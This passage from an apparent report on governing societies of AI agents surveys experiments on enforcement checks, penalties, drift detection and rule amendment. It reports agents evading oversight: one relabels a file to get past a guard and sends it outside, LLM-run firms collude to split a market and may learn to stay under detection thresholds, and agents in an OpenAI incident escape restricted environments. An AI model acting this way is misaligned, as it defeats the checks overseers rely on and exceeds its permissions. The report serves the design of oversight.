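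In theory, the design guarantees that any critical action taken satisfied the rules in force at the time, provided that every critical action goes through the check. Research City's rules did not cover its shared computers, which is how one agent came to cite another lab's experiment. A check has the same weakness if agents can reach a resource without going through it.

The guarantee also assumes that the programmed condition matches the intent of the rule. A lab could satisfy "two doses" by testing 10 milligrams and 10.1 milligrams. The condition could require the higher dose to be at least four times the lower, but someone has to foresee the problem first, and four times the dose may be unsafe for some supplements. Li and colleagues accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" will never become a precise condition, and would leave such cases to written policy or human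 review.

### When the check trusts the wrong record

A check can fail even when every action goes through it. In Abdullah X's experiment, one guard checked the file's current label, which agents could change. In one episode, an agent recognised that the label ruled out using the better specialist, relabelled the file, and sent it outside. The guard let it through because the new label allowed it.

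All 22 violations under this guard happened in the 96 episodes where relabelling could hide the restriction. A guard that checked the original restriction and any genuine approvals prevented every violation in the matching episodes. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, so a society that tested the weaker guard with a different model might have missed the flaw. A research society would make the same mistake if its software checked trials against "usual design: one dose" in shared memory instead of the charter.

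No violations occurred under either the detailed written rule or the better guard. Agents with the written rule never attempted a forbidden action, while the guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes. In 44 of these, the agent still finished the task within the rules after the refusal.

Some agents recover less well from false reports. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger accepts or rejects every action. Agents that trusted a false report made about 900 futile attempts in a simulated week. The ledger rejected them all, so the falsehood never entered the official history, but in a research society each attempt could use up computing time. These agents followed fixed procedures and could not learn from a rejection. In another test, language models replaced them and gave up on a resource already in use,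 whereas the original agents had retried about 41 times.

### Penalties in a simulated market

Enforcement can also come after an action, as penalties. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a market with two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, the firms decided how much of each of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose, so both firms could earn more if each specialised in a different product. The firms could not talk to each other but could see past prices and market shares.

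Six pairings of models played under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules. In the second, the firms' prompts included a constitution that forbade collusion and dividing up the market. The third used a governance graph, a public list of the standings a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. A firm starts in good standing and can move to a warning, then a fine, then a suspension.

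A program with fixed thresholds looks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program applies and logs the penalties, and it can only make moves in the graph. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%. Warnings and suspensions lapse after a while, and two rounds of good behaviour earn a credit that reduces a fine.

| Result over 90 runs per arrangement | No rules | Written constitution | Governance graph |
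|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The constitution had no reliable effect. Compared with having no rules, it lowered the average level of collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph lowered average collusion in all six pairings.

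Firms received at least one warning, fine or other intervention in 81 of the 90 runs, so the graph did not work by threat alone. They also got a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to improve it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this feedback from that of the fines. The program that detected collusion relied partly on the same measures the researchers used to score collusion, so firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds without competing much harder.

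A written rule worked far better in Abdullah X's experiment, perhaps because sending a file is a single, recognisable act and the agents had a permitted alternative that brought almost the same reward. Firms divide up a market gradually, and each step can look like an ordinary attempt to make a profit. Institutional drift seems more like dividing up a market than sending a file.

### Whether the market result carries over to research

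Asaria and colleagues cite the market experiment in support of their principle that designers should build institutions instead of relying on instructions. The result probably applies best to rules whose violations software can count. For example, software can count the doses in a trial, but it can't judge whether a lab interpreted the results honestly. The market researchers could also calculate how much firms would produce if each competed independently, but nobody can calculate how many of Research City's labs should have chosen to study growth. This makes excessive agreement among labs harder to detect.

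Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a lab saves $1,000 by skipping the second dose, and audits catch one such case in five. The penalty must then be at least $5,000. If the lab has only $2,000 of credit to lose, audits would have to catch at least half of all violations. A heavy penalty could also make labs hide their mistakes, which would damage the society's failure records.

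Publishing a limit can lead agents to treat it as a target. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and none could receive credit for a request above 30 units. Among 256 requests from agents that needed less than 30 and had been told to maximise the group's total benefit, two were for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden and 16 when it was visible. When agents were also told to request only what the task needed, none asked for exactly 30. Similarly, a two-dose minimum might lead labs to test exactly two doses when a question needs four.

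### Repeating old tasks

Enforcement covers only the rules that somebody has turned into conditions. A society could detect other changes by holding back some of its original tasks and repeating them at intervals. Suppose the mayor sets aside 20 reports in January, each claiming "no effect" after testing one dose, and the society's reviewers reject 18. In July they review the same reports and reject 9, a shift that nobody might notice from any single decision. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. If the reviewers' true rejection rate is still 90%, they will reject 16 or fewer of the 20 about 13% of the time by chance.

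The reports have to stay out of shared memory so that the reviewers can't look up their earlier answers. Giving the same reports to a fresh agent that has only the charter would also help. If that agent still rejects most of them, the society's memory is the likely source of the change. If it accepts them too, the underlying model may have changed.

These tests would miss drift that appears only under pressure, such as when a project is running out of money. Agents may also behave better if they recognise a test. A different answer is not always worse, since the reviewers may have learned that one dose is enough for some supplements. Somebody therefore has to examine the reasons for a change.

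No published experiment seems to use held-back tasks to detect drift in a society of agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest proposal, a measure called goal drift that compares agents' initial objectives with their behaviour after long interaction. It too is untested. Bisconti and colleagues also warn that agents supervising other agents may share their biases and fail along with them, and recommend several different sources of oversight, with separate authority for each supervisor.

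A society can also monitor how often its checks are triggered. In the simulated settlement, saboteurs damaged a mine and a tribunal had to decide who was responsible. Its records normally showed whether a warning had appeared suddenly, and a sudden warning prompted a closer examination. When Marsden and colleagues deleted half or more of this information, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 in 102 cases. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine check looked better. The clearest sign of trouble was the drop in warnings classed as sudden, from 35 to zero.

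In a research society, the equivalent might be how often reviewers ask for a second dose. A fall to zero could mean that every lab now includes one, or that reviewers no longer ask when it is missing. The fall alone doesn't show which, so it is a reason to investigate.

### Replacing agents that have drifted

Replacing an agent may achieve little if its successor reads the same memory. In Chen's experiment, whether an agent kept a rule depended heavily on which model had written its summary. The society would therefore have to reset the memory too, which could erase useful lessons.

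The settlement experiment shows that a society can replace agents without losing track of its work. Marsden and colleagues shut agents down mid-task and started new sessions ten simulated minutes later. In all three runs, the new sessions recovered their duties from the ledger, and the ledger accepted no piece of work twice. In another test, language models replaced all the original agents and reported 2,581 completed duties, none of them falsely. Because there were no false reports, the test did not show whether the ledger would have caught one.

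None of these agents had drifted before the researchers replaced them, and none was looking for a way around the ledger. No one has yet tested whether a replacement would return to the original rules or pick up the bad ones again from old records.

### Who may change the rules

A charter needs an amendment procedure, since its drafters will not get everything right. The main proposals differ in who can make a change.

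| Arrangement | What it would catch | What it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of powers | Agents rewriting the rules that judge them | Poor decisions that the founding rules allow | A detailed design with unfinished experiments |
| Appeals and a register of precedents | Inconsistent readings; exceptions that spread | Violations that nobody disputes; bad precedents | Theoretical argument |
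| Human approval | Changes that no person has seen | Many small changes that add up | One system with eight approved principles |

AgentCity, the economy designed by Ruan and Zhang, has three levels of rules. Humans write the founding rules and, for now, the procedures for making and applying other rules. Agents write only the rules for particular tasks, and before these take effect, software rejects any that break the founding rules. Agents therefore decide what work gets done but cannot change how the system evaluates them, for example by making a poor reputation fade faster. Only a human panel can amend the founding rules. At least five members must take part, and nobody connected with an agent in the case may sit on the panel.

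Agents may be less likely to follow the most important rules if humans set them. Ruan and Zhang cite research following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, which found that people comply better with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules that others impose. It is unknown whether agents do the same. The planned AgentCity experiment would compare 200 agents under no rules, rules in their prompts, enforced contracts, and contracts plus economic incentives, which could show what each layer adds.

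*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) takes a broader approach, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four, which gives 16 institutions. One is a constitution with an amendment procedure. Another hears appeals and keeps a register of precedents. A third preserves the values the constitution is meant to serve and monitors whether behaviour still matches them.

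The register would have helped in the two-dose case. Its entry could have recorded that the mayor allowed one lab to test a single dose because the lab was short of the supplement, and that the decision did not apply to other trials. A lab with the same shortage could then have cited the case to ask for the same treatment, but a lab that only wanted to save money could not have.

Ruan also applied the framework to OpenClaw, a large open network of agents with different owners, and found at most 19% of 64 expected functions in its public documentation. The framework is a useful checklist, but it cannot show that filling the gaps would prevent drift. Ruan recommends all 16 institutions but acknowledges that the need for them still lacks empirical support.

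Having a person approve each amendment is the simplest arrangement, and it is manageable because amendments should be much rarer than new records. But a person can approve a long series of changes that each seem reasonable. In Andy Hall's experiment, where the constitution kept getting longer, someone who saw the additions one at a time might not have objected to any of them. It would be safer to compare each proposed version with the original charter as well as with the current one.

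### When a society improves its own judges

Research has four stages: proposing a question, allocating resources, doing the work and evaluating the result. Asaria and colleagues point out that once agents handle all four, they could respond to a call for proposals to design better researchers, tools or judges. The society would then change the institutions that determine its future work. Research City has not run such a call, and its designers do not claim that one would succeed.

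It is hard to tell whether a new judge is better than the current one. Suppose a lab shows that its new judge's scores predict later reviews more accurately than the current judge's do. If agents also write those reviews, and they have come to prefer small, safe projects, a judge with the same preference will look more accurate as the research gets less ambitious. The society needs a measure that its own agents do not control, such as reviews by outside scientists.

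Asaria and colleagues would keep the compute budget under human control, because it is the mayor's only means of control that a society cannot change by rewriting text. If new judges turn out to be bad, they can waste only the compute that humans have already provided, and the mayor can decline to provide more.

Control of the budget limits how much a society can do, but not what it does. The limit weakens as the agents become more efficient. If they learn to train models with 30% less computing, the same budget covers about 43% more training. The limit disappears if agents can obtain computing power elsewhere, and the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident did get out of their restricted environments. The mayor also has to set the next budget partly from the society's reports on itself. Control of the budget is therefore a good last resort, but the mayor needs independent evidence to know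 when to use it.

### Rules that preserve early mistakes

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a society will know least when it writes its first rules. A charter that agents cannot change, backed by software that blocks every exception, would protect a mistaken rule as well as a good one. For instance, a strict check enforcing Amazon's ban on 100 epochs could outlast the data that justified the ban. Ruan recommends building institutions before habits become hard to change, but building them early makes this problem more likely.

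One safeguard is to give rules an expiry date. Each rule in Constraint State Governance has a field for this, so the ban on training for 100 epochs could lapse after three months, or as soon as the team replaced its data. But if a rule lapses without anyone noticing, that is also a form of drift. For important rules, it would be better for the expiry date to trigger a review, with the rule staying in force until somebody decided whether to keep it.

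Scheduled reviews can use the enforcement log as evidence. If the two-dose check rejected 40 reports in a year and the mayor later granted exceptions for 35 of them, the rule is probably too strict. Li and colleagues would let a learning system use such evidence to propose a change, but the proposal would have to go through the same governance process as any other. Otherwise, agents under pressure to succeed could gradually loosen the rules that get in their way.

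A society can also test a change before adopting it. For three months, half the labs could report "no effect" after testing a single dose, while the rest still tested two. The society would repeat a random sample of the single-dose trials at a higher dose and count the missed effects. All labs would return to the old rule when the trial ended, unless the mayor approved the new one. The society would need to label records from the trial so that agents do not mistake them for records of the usual design.

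Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a similar method to choose their penalties. They compared several versions of the governance graph in small tests, tried the best ones on a different family of models, and froze one version before collecting the final results. They did not test changing the graph while a market was running, and left rules for safe updates to future work.
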